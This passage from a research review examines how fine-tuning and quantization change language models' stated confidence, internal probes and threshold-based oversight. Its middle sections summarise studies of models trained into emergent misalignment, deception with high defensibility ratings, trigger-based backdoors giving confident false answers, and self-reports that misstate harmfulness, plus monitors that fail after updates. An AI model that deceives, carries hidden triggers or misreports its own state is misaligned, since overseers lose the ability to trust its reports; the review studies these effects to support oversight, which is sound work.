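The models are also a poor baseline before fine-tuning, because they weren't really attempting the tasks. Comparing the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with the last is fairer. The ratio fell in 110 of the 216 configurations, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

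Still, the ratio could fall by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next. For Qwen2.5-14B on translation, the confidence score that ranked outputs well in the first few epochs was no longer the best later. A score chosen after the third epoch may therefore not work after the fourth.

Answer probability mostly moved as Wang and colleagues would predict. For Llama 3.1 8B on reading comprehension, it rose on 51% of the questions even though the answer got worse, while the opposite happened on only 12%. When asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place, one model answered correctly with a confidence score of 0.39 before fine-tuning and incorrectly with a score of 0.70 afterwards. On some tasks, probabilities were also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data, regardless of answer quality. Agreement among sampled outputs tended to err the other way, falling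 even when quality rose.

### Forgetting other skills

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors, which raised its accuracy on questions about those authors from 53.5% to 83.5%. The model got worse at much else, losing 19.6 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The researchers also asked it to state its confidence, from 0 to 100, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy there was 13.9 points lower than before the fine-tuning, and its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 14.7 points higher (worse) on a scale of 0 to 100.

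Their gentler method, FINCH, changes the learning rate *η*, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Under certain assumptions, they prove that the forgetting caused by one small update is at most proportional to *η*√*L*, where *L* is the current training loss. FINCH therefore sets

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}}$$

with a constant *κ*, so that the model takes smaller steps while the material is still new to it. The model learned the invented authors almost as well (83.3%). On TruthfulQA, it lost only 2.6 points of accuracy, and its Brier score rose by 9.1 points.

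The Brier score rises when accuracy falls, even if the model states exactly the same confidence as before. When an answer given with confidence *p* changes from right to wrong, its penalty rises from (1 − *p*)² to *p*², an increase of 2*p* − 1. A fall in accuracy of Δ*a* therefore adds about

$$\Delta a \,(2p - 1)$$

Prashant and colleagues don't report average confidence, so the last column of the table uses an assumed average of 90%. Ghosh and colleagues found that small Qwen models usually state at least 90% confidence. All figures are changes on TruthfulQA, in points.

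| Training data | Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier change expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | Standard | −13.9 | +14.7 | +11.1 |
| Invented authors | FINCH | −2.6 | +9.1 | +2.1 |
| Chemistry | Standard | −5.9 | +1.4 | +4.7 |
| Chemistry | FINCH | +0.2 | +2.6 | −0.2 |
| Galician | Standard | −7.8 | +6.2 | +6.2 |
| Galician | FINCH | −4.0 | +3.3 | +3.2 |

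For the invented authors, lower accuracy would account for about three quarters of the increase under standard fine-tuning but less than a quarter of the increase under FINCH. That leaves 3.6 points unexplained for standard fine-tuning and 7.0 for FINCH. If the true average confidence was 75%, the unexplained amounts would be about equal. FINCH's advantage on the Brier score therefore seems to come from preserving accuracy, and there is little sign that it preserved the quality of the confidence numbers.

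The other training sets gave different results. After standard training on chemistry, the Brier score rose by less than the drop in accuracy alone would predict, which is consistent with a fall in stated confidence. After training on Galician, a language related to Portuguese, the score rose by almost exactly the amount expected if stated confidence had not changed. Stated confidence may therefore have fallen after the chemistry training but not after the Galician training, even though the model and test questions were the same.

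These estimates are rough because the accuracy and confidence figures appear to come from different prompts, and because the Brier score can also rise when a model becomes less confident in its right answers. The Galician results for standard fine-tuning are identical to those for another method in the same table, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

The results with invented authors also seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that training on unknown material helps calibration. But Wang and colleagues measured answer probability, mostly on science questions much like the training data, while Prashant and colleagues measured stated confidence on an unrelated test. Training on new facts may keep a model calibrated on the subject it is learning and still make its stated confidence less reliable on other subjects.

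### Wrong answers the model can still recognise

Training a model on false answers teaches it errors directly. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. Another model scored how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five grades. In an example from a smaller model, the mildest wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, an intermediate one puts it in London, and the most extreme has it "floating in the Gulf of Mexico".

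They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each grade. The more wrong the training answers, the more often the model gave *misaligned* answers, meaning harmful or ill-intentioned ones, to unrelated questions. For arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest grade to over 60% with the most extreme. The model's general abilities were mostly unaffected.

To test whether the fine-tuned models still favoured the truth, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues gave them new questions with six options: the true answer and one wrong answer from each grade. The answers the models wrote themselves were about as wrong as those in their training data, but when they chose from the list, they still gave the true answer more probability. The result from a truthfulness probe was less clear, because it separated true answers from the trained kind of wrong answer less well than before. Some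 of the knowledge needed to recognise the errors had survived, and in that case the checking view predicts lower stated confidence. Multiple-choice tests, which most compression studies use, could therefore miss much of the damage.

A second experiment changed one fact at a time, such as the result of the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership. The researchers produced two sets of training answers for each false claim. For the first set, they told the model to answer incorrectly and never acknowledge that the claim was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true. Models trained on either set repeated the falsehood, but those trained on the first usually kept a stronger internal signal for the true version. The models trained on the first set also gave more misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 facts. Two models can therefore give the same wrong answer even though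 only one retains the information needed to check it.

The study measured the fine-tuned models' activations rather than their stated confidence. It tracked shifts along *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. While the models answered 50 neutral questions, their activations shifted most along the vectors for overconfidence, dishonesty and machiavellianism, and the shift was larger when the training data was more wrong.

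The models may have become more overconfident partly by imitating the tone of the wrong answers, which stated absurd things flatly. The prompts that produced those answers forbade hedging and asked for errors stated as firmly as the truth. The correct answers used for comparison followed the same rule against hedging, so the rule alone can't explain why overconfidence grew with wrongness. But in a smaller model, the more wrong texts already scored higher for overconfidence before any fine-tuning. Since none of the wrong answers were hesitant, the experiment can't separate the effect of false content from that of a confident style.

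### Defending an answer without rating it as true

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on nearly 22,000 scenarios in which the target answer was the unethical option. The training data contained no confidence ratings and no instructions to deceive. After training, the model rated each of its answers on two ten-step scales: how likely the answer was to be factually correct, which is stated confidence, and how firmly the model could defend it if challenged, which the researchers call commitment. Another model judged which answers were deceptive.

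Among questions the model answered deceptively both before and after training, the share of answers with a commitment of at least 85% rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench, a test built around conflicting motives and outside pressure. On MASK, a test of honesty, it rose from 8% to 37%. The training made the model rate its deceptive answers as easier to defend, but hardly changed its average stated confidence that they were true.

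An overseer would want the rating of truth, while readers respond more to qualities that go with commitment. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt without seeing the ratings, they said they would be more likely to follow the higher-commitment one 78% of the time. The original Qwen3-32B's stated confidence also separated deceptive answers from the rest better than its commitment did, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 on the two tests, compared with 0.73 and 0.72. The model gave different numbers here when the prompt asked about truth and defensibility separately, which complicates the view that stated confidence reports commitment.

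Other training can also raise a model's stated confidence in false answers. Asad and colleagues tested published models that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. When the trigger was present, Gemma-3-27B's average stated confidence in its false answers was 84%, and Qwen2.5-72B's was 87%. For the Qwen model, neither stated confidence nor commitment separated false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs close to 0.5.

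These results fit the commitment view's prediction that a model trained to give wrong answers reliably will be confident in them. They would also fit a model that had learned to report high confidence in every answer. The tests included only the six of 12 model-trigger combinations that behaved as intended, so they show that such models can exist, but not how common they are.

The difference may come from what the training rewarded. The ethical scenarios taught Qwen3-32B to prefer a certain kind of action, which the model could learn without changing its assessment of any fact. The trigger training presented false statements as the correct answers to factual questions. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the models in *Knowingly Wrong* also learned false answers and still gave more probability to the true answer when they chose from a list.

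### Models that describe themselves as harmful or safe

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports that three sizes of GPT-4.1 gave more harmful answers, and rated themselves as more harmful, after fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Across 15 versions, the correlation between self-rating and behaviour was 0.79. If a model can report that it has become harmful, perhaps it could also report that its answers have become less reliable.

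The self-rating recovered faster than the behaviour, though. After further training on correct trivia answers, the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Someone who relied on the self-rating would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found a sharper split in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned AI system or a misaligned one fitted it better.

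| Training data | Chose the "misaligned" description | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The model trained on insecure code also tended not to identify its harmful answers as its own. When asked to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97% of the time if that answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was harmful.

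The two studies' results differ partly because of how the models were questioned. On the rating scale that both studies used, the models trained on code, security or legal data scored between 0.28 and 0.41, well above the original model's 0.04 and similar to the 0.36 average of the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code. This partial change showed up on the scale but not in the forced choice between two descriptions.

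All these results concern how models describe themselves, not the confidence they state in their answers. For example, a model that describes itself as harmful can still be well calibrated. The results show that a model's reports about itself can change along with its behaviour or separately from it, depending on the training data.

### Why the damage differs from compression

Fine-tuning gives a model new text to imitate, so it can change the model's stated confidence as well as its answers, as the training view predicts. Compression provides no such text, which may be why stated confidence changed little in the studies of mild quantization. Guo and colleagues used fine-tuning to make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, but fine-tuning can also undo such a match. The loss of accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict the change in confidence. In the estimates for Qwen3-4B, training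 on chemistry and training on Galician reduced accuracy by similar amounts, but stated confidence seems to have fallen only after the chemistry training.

One could test directly whether the style of the training text affects stated confidence by writing the same wrong answers in a firm version and a hesitant version, then fine-tuning a copy of the same model on each. If both copies lost the same amount of accuracy but stated different confidence, the difference would have to come from the style. None of the studies here made that comparison, and the only one that graded its training answers by how wrong they were used only firm answers.

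## Whether a degraded model carries a usable sign of its own damage

When a degraded model states high confidence in a wrong answer, the damage may have destroyed the information that could have warned the user, or that information may still be in the model but missing from its stated confidence. If the checking view is right, severe damage should destroy the information. Under the training and commitment views, it could survive without being reported, and under the measurement view, a different question might bring it out. A probe or further training could recover the information only if it is still there.

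### Models that cannot report their own quantization

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether models can detect a change to their own weights. Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which people don't recognise an impairment caused by brain damage or disease, such as paralysis on one side of the body. The comparison with language models is loose because the damage in people disrupts self-monitoring that used to work, while Izawa and colleagues think language models probably never developed it.

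The experiment used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, each with 16-bit weights and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions made with GPTQ, AWQ and simple rounding. The models answered three questions, each in 240 wordings and without reasoning first: whether anyone had modified them internally, whether their weights were quantized, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits.

The 8-bit versions answered much as the 16-bit ones did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the results varied widely with the quantization method. The researchers attribute the changes to a general loss of ability. Some patients with anosognosia recognise their impairment after watching a video of themselves, so the researchers also showed each model one of its own answers before asking the same questions, but this brought no consistent improvement.

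A linear probe could tell from a model's activations how heavily the model had been quantized. The researchers gave the same prompts to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions of each model and trained the probe to tell the three apart, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. At the last token of the prompt, the probe was almost always right from the first quantized layer onward, and its accuracy stayed above 80% in the last third of the layers. The versions' written answers were much harder to tell apart. When the 16-bit model read them, a probe on its activations identified which version had written each answer just under 40% of the time.

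The probe worked equally well when it had only the direction of the activations and not their size. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) helps explain this, since it reports that 4-bit weights mostly rotate a model's activations, by about 12° on average at the input to the output layer. If the length of an activation vector *h* stays the same, rotating it by an angle *θ* changes it by

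$$\frac{\|\hat{h} - h\|}{\|h\|} = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos\theta)}$$

which is about 22% for 12.5°. A consistent change of that size is easy for a probe to detect, even if most answers stay the same.

### Training a model to report its bit-width

Izawa and colleagues then tried to train the models to report the change. Training on text had little success. A 16-bit model trained to name the bit-width behind a single text was right only 35% to 39% of the time. When it could compare texts from all three versions, it identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. The signs of 4-bit quantization are therefore visible mainly when a text can be compared with a better one, which a model reviewing one of its own answers doesn't have.

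Training on the internal signal worked much better. The researchers added the same small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions of a model, and trained it to output the correct bit-width. The prompts were identical for all three versions, so the adapter could only use differences in their activations. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and later reached 100%. In a control with three identical 16-bit copies, accuracy stayed at chance.

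However, the adapter had learned to recognize signs specific to one quantization method. On 8-bit models made with AWQ or simple rounding, it always reported 16-bit precision. Its accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers changed only GPTQ's group size, the number of weights that share one rounding scale. Training on GPTQ and AWQ together didn't solve the problem.

### Why a bit-width is not a warning

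Even if a model always reported its bit-width accurately, a reader couldn't tell from that whether an answer is wrong, or even whether quantization made the model worse. The table shows how many points each model's MMLU-Pro score changed after quantization.

| Model | 16-bit score | 8-bit GPTQ | 8-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit simple rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
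| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −4.3 | −4.1 | −6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −0.2 | −18.8 | −2.8 | −25.5 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.3 | −2.5 | −43.3 |

The probe recognised the 8-bit GPTQ models nearly perfectly, although they had lost almost no accuracy. An adapter trained on GPTQ would have described the 8-bit AWQ version of Gemma, which had lost 19 points, as an intact 16-bit model. The signal can therefore flag a model that still works well and miss one that is damaged. The signs that Wang and Bagci tested, such as broken formatting, also failed to show how much ability a new model had lost.

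A model's bit-width is also the same for every question, so it can't indicate which answers are wrong. If a model learned to subtract 20 points from its stated confidence whenever it detected 4-bit weights, its average confidence would fall but its AUROC would stay the same. The right amount to subtract would depend on the quantization method, since Qwen3-32B lost one point under 4-bit GPTQ and 43 under simple rounding.

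### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Intact models do carry internal signals of how likely they are to answer correctly. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They had each model answer each question 50 times and took the share of right answers as its accuracy on that question. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked, in a separate prompt, how likely it was to solve the problem.

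Both probes worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions and the second up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But they used different directions in the activations. The cosine similarity of two directions *u* and *v* is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It was below 0.04 in every layer.

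Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so a low value shows only that the probes share no direction. When the researchers compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, the average angle between the sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets (79°). Nor does a right angle make the two quantities independent. If Σ is the covariance of the activations *h*, the covariance of the two probe readings is

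$$\text{Cov}(u \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = u^{\top} \Sigma\, v$$

which can be large even when *u* · *v* is zero. Stated confidence could therefore still rise and fall with accuracy to some extent.

The prompt also affected the relationship between the accuracy and confidence directions. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as the difference between average activations for high and low values. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written any reasoning, so the request for a solution must have caused the reversal.

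They also showed that the information about accuracy can be used to correct the confidence a model states. Adding a multiple of the confidence direction to the activations raised or lowered stated confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics test MATH, average stated confidence ranged from 18% to 86%, compared with 45% in the unmodified model. They then used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem, and added as much of the confidence direction as would make the model state that estimate. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

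The corrected numbers are the probe's estimates, so anyone with access to the activations could use those estimates directly. The experiment is useful because it shows that these intact models had information about their accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the components that retrieve facts are mostly different from those that raise stated confidence. The same correction might work on a compressed model if compression preserves the accuracy signal, but Miao and Ungar didn't test this.

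### Training the model to state what it holds

Probes require access to a model's activations, which users of commercial services don't have. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to express the information in its stated confidence. Before this training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia questions, and nearly 98% of its ratings were at the top of the scale. Probes on its activations had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the layer and position.

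For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. His preregistered plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every question with a low target, so the model learned to state 95% every time.

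He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, a change he hadn't planned. The AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.774. In a control that assigned the same targets to questions at random, it was 0.501, so the gain didn't come from practising the format. The trained model used almost only two numbers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |

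Average confidence was about 50%, close to the model's accuracy of 49.7%, but only because errors of 17 to 18 points in opposite directions cancelled out. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.18. The model's answers also changed during training, and accuracy fell by 7.5 points, so part of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to classify. The improvement was found in a single run on one small model, after the planned test had failed.

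Cacioli himself notes that the trained model may also have learned to recognise kinds of questions that the original model always got right or always got wrong. If so, its stated confidence might not fall after the model is damaged.

### Which signals survive a change of programming language

Probes also have to work on inputs unlike those used to train them. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each was correct. They tried to predict whether the program passed its tests and whether the model's verdict was right. For example, a model that rejects a faulty program has given the right verdict even though the program is wrong.

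The simplest signal was the probability of "Yes" or, for the second task, of the verdict the model gave. Another was a linear probe on the activations of one layer. A third was a probe on only the small part of those activations that controlled the verdict. The researchers found this part by searching for six dimensions that, when copied from the model's run on one program into its run on another, made the model give the first program's verdict on the second. None of these signals was stated confidence. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over Python, C++ and Java, for tests in the language used for training and in a different one.

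| Model | Signal | Program correct, same → other language | Verdict right, same → other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probability | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.644 → 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe on one layer | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.761 → 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe on verdict dimensions | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.758 → 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probability | 0.696 → 0.691 | 0.542 → 0.536 |
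| gpt-oss-20b | Probe on one layer | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.774 → 0.668 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe on verdict dimensions | 0.846 → 0.666 | 0.713 → 0.646 |

The probabilities lost almost nothing, because they are hardly fitted to any one language. The probes started better but lost between 0.03 and 0.18. In gpt-oss-20b, no trained method stayed reliably better than the probability at predicting whether a program was correct. The probe on verdict dimensions held up best for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts but had no such advantage in gpt-oss-20b.

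Changing the task hurt probe performance more than changing the language did. Qwen3-Coder's ordinary verdict probe had an AUROC of 0.699 on competition problems but 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, on practical tasks that used software libraries. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) found a similar weakness on medical questions, where probes for factual errors in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters lost 0.12 and 0.21 AUROC on two other question sets.

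The code probes detected much of their signal from the difficulty of the problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, every method's AUROC for program correctness fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language. In Qwen3-Coder, a probe that used activations from before the model wrote any code did as well in the original language (0.891) as one that used the judgment of the finished program (0.886). After the model is damaged, such a probe might still detect difficulty but not that the model now fails on problems it used to solve.

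### Probes on models that have changed

Researchers can compare two probes to tell whether damage has destroyed a signal or only changed its form. One probe is trained before the damage and left unchanged, and the other is trained on the damaged model. If only the old probe fails, the signal still exists in a different form. If both fail, the damage has probably destroyed the signal, or at least made it undetectable to that kind of probe.

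Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared old and new probes for safety topics such as harmful requests and private information, using Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. After quantization, the AUROC of the old probes fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of 840 tests. After fine-tuning with adapters, it fell that much in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the model was also quantized to 4 bits. New probes recovered most of the loss, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information within the model rather than removed it. But these probes classified the user's prompt, and a model can recognise a harmful request without being able to detect its own errors.

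There is less evidence about correctness. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes separated true from false answers with AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, so a good deal of information about truth remains after 4-bit quantization. The study didn't test 16-bit versions, so it can't show how much was lost. The answers also came from the test sets rather than the models. Gemma 3 27B caught its own errors less easily than errors researchers had supplied, and probes may also be worse at detecting a model's own errors.

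*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small share of a model's weights improved linear probes' detection of false answers in some cases and worsened it in others.

Weak models offer an indirect comparison with degraded ones. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, converted activations to a common form so that a probe trained on one model could run on another. The probes predicted which answer to a multiple-choice question was right. On TruthfulQA, probes from other models were close to chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate of six models, but a probe trained on that model worked well. The information was therefore present in a different form. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.682, compared with 0.960 for one with 70 billion, so much of the information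 seems to have been missing from the smaller model. Damage could plausibly have either effect, though a small model isn't the same as a damaged large one.

The case that models carry information about their errors that they don't report is therefore strongest for intact models, and plausible for mildly quantized ones, on which most of Duan's probes still worked. It is largely untested for severely damaged models. Khan and colleagues, for example, didn't train probes on their 3-bit Qwen3 models. Probes might have shown whether the activations still held signs of error that the answer probabilities had lost.

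## What this means for overseers who act on stated confidence

A *threshold rule* flags an answer for review by a person or another check when the model's stated confidence is below a set value, and accepts it otherwise. An overseer using this rule hopes that most errors will be among the flagged answers and that the rule will flag more answers if the model gets worse. When accuracy falls but stated confidence doesn't, the rule doesn't flag more answers, and the errors may no longer be concentrated among the ones it does flag.

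### A thousand answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and the rule sends the 200 least confident to reviewers. Of those 200, 60% are right, so the reviewers find 80 errors. The other 20 errors pass among the 800 accepted answers. Damage then cuts the model's accuracy to 70% and leaves its confidence levels unchanged, so 200 answers still fall below the threshold. For *N* answers with accuracy *a*, of which reviewers check *R* and find a share *q* to be wrong, the number of errors that pass is

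$$\text{passed} = N(1-a) - Rq$$

| Model | Answers reviewed | Errors found | Errors passed | Error rate of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 200 | 80 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Damaged, confidence no longer ranks answers | 200 | 60 | 240 | 30% |
| Damaged, confidence ranks answers perfectly | 200 | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |

The damaged model makes 300 errors and the reviewers still check only 200 answers, so even with perfect ranking, 100 errors pass, five times as many as before. The overseer sees the same number of alerts in all three cases.

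The reviewers' findings can also mislead. If the model's confidence no longer ranks its answers by how likely they are to be right, the reviewers find 60 errors where they used to find 80, so the model seems to have improved. They find many more errors than before, which would alert them to the damage, only if the ranking stays good.

The intact model's confidence in this example separates right answers from wrong ones better than many real models' confidence does. Treated as two levels, above and below the threshold, it has an AUROC of 0.83. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66 for the stated confidence of eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Compressed versions of the models ran on a laptop and answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a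 school science test.

Shen also tested fixed thresholds for accepting answers when accuracy falls, though he lowered accuracy by using harder questions rather than by degrading the models. For five models, he chose thresholds on the science questions to keep the error rate of accepted answers at or below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. The thresholds still accepted 99.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, and about 31% of those were wrong. They accepted 96% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and half of those were wrong.

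Sending more cases to review doesn't guarantee that the accepted answers are right. Gemma-3-4B's rule sent 86% of the TruthfulQA answers to review, but half of the few it accepted were wrong. Ferdous's rule for photographs with glare also handed off more pictures than before, yet it let through more errors.

The median stated confidence in Shen's study was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, whether the model was guessing or got 92% of the questions right. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy came closer to a nearly fixed level of confidence.

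### What people do with confident answers

The example assumes that reviewers catch every error they are shown. If they catch only 70%, the number of errors that pass rises from 20 to 44 for the intact model, and from 100 to 160 for the damaged model with perfect ranking. Better ranking sends reviewers more errors, so the result depends more on their skill.

Readers tend to trust answers too much even when no one has damaged the model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence. When people read the models' normal explanations, their confidence had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the models' own, across several models and on both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the difference came from people who were highly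 confident in answers that were often wrong.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people notice flawed reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture of a social situation, a model's moral judgment of it and the reasoning behind the judgment. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the judgment and their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

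| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice and also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the reasoning of six current models. Participants who missed an error trusted the model about as much as those who had read sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23). Those who noticed an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99.

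The researchers also varied verbal rather than numerical confidence, using words such as "definitely" or "might" in the reasoning. Participants reported an error in 40.5% of cases when the tone was confident, 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when it was hedged, while their trust hardly changed. These averages must include cases with sound reasoning, because they are well below the average for the three kinds of flaw. Part of the difference may therefore come from fewer false alarms under a confident tone rather than more missed errors. Either way, reviewers would object less often to a model that sounds sure.

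The problem remains when a model replaces the human reviewer. The six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected 70% to 94% of the contradictions but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. A prompt specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90% but also caused false alarms on half of the sound reasoning.

### What a certificate can promise

An overseer can try to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. Shen calls his version *certified deferral*. It takes 200 labelled questions, tries each confidence value the model used as a threshold, and keeps the lowest one for which the error rate of accepted answers is very probably within a set limit. If *k* of *n* accepted answers were wrong, the highest plausible error rate *U* is the solution of

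$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = \delta$$

where *δ* is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails, here 5%. In words, if the true error rate were *U*, a sample with *k* errors or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Trying many thresholds gives chance more opportunities to produce a good result, so Shen divides *δ* by the number of thresholds.

The method certified a threshold for three of the 22 combinations of model and test when the limit was 20% errors, and for none when the limit was 10%. Sample size explains part of this. Qwen2.5-14B got about 8% of the science questions wrong, or roughly 16 in a sample of 200. The highest plausible error rate for such a sample is about 12%, which is over the 10% limit even before the correction for trying several thresholds.

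Two of the three certificates depended little on stated confidence. Qwen2.5-14B's threshold on the science test accepted 99.8% of its answers and lowered the error rate only from 8.2% to 8.1%. Qwen2.5-7B's accepted 93.3% and lowered the error rate from 12.1% to 10.8%. Both certificates rested mainly on the models' accuracy, which damage reduces. The third, for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, depended more on confidence. Its threshold accepted 43.6% of the answers and lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

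Just as an order-preserving correction can't raise AUROC, Shen proves that it can't improve a threshold rule. If *g* is the correction, the answers accepted at a threshold *τ* on the corrected scale are exactly those accepted at the matching threshold on the original scale:

$$\{i : g(c_i) \ge \tau\} = \{i : c_i \ge g^{-1}(\tau)\}$$

The correction can make a threshold's meaning clearer, but it doesn't give the overseer any new combinations of workload and error rate to choose from.

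A second proof shows that if a model always states more than 50% confidence, temperature scaling cannot bring its confidence below 50%. If the model also gets fewer than half its answers right, its ECE stays above 0.5 − *a*, where *a* is its accuracy. This limit applied to eight of the 22 combinations. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, got 22.4% right on TruthfulQA, so its ECE could not fall below 0.276, and temperature scaling left it at 0.283. *Platt scaling*, which adds a constant before converting back to a probability, reduced it to 0.060. A badly damaged model that still states high confidence would need this kind of correction.

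The certificate depends on later questions resembling the labelled ones and on the same model answering them. Quantization, new kinds of input or further fine-tuning can invalidate it, and the rule doesn't alert the overseer when this happens.

### Recalibrating the version in use

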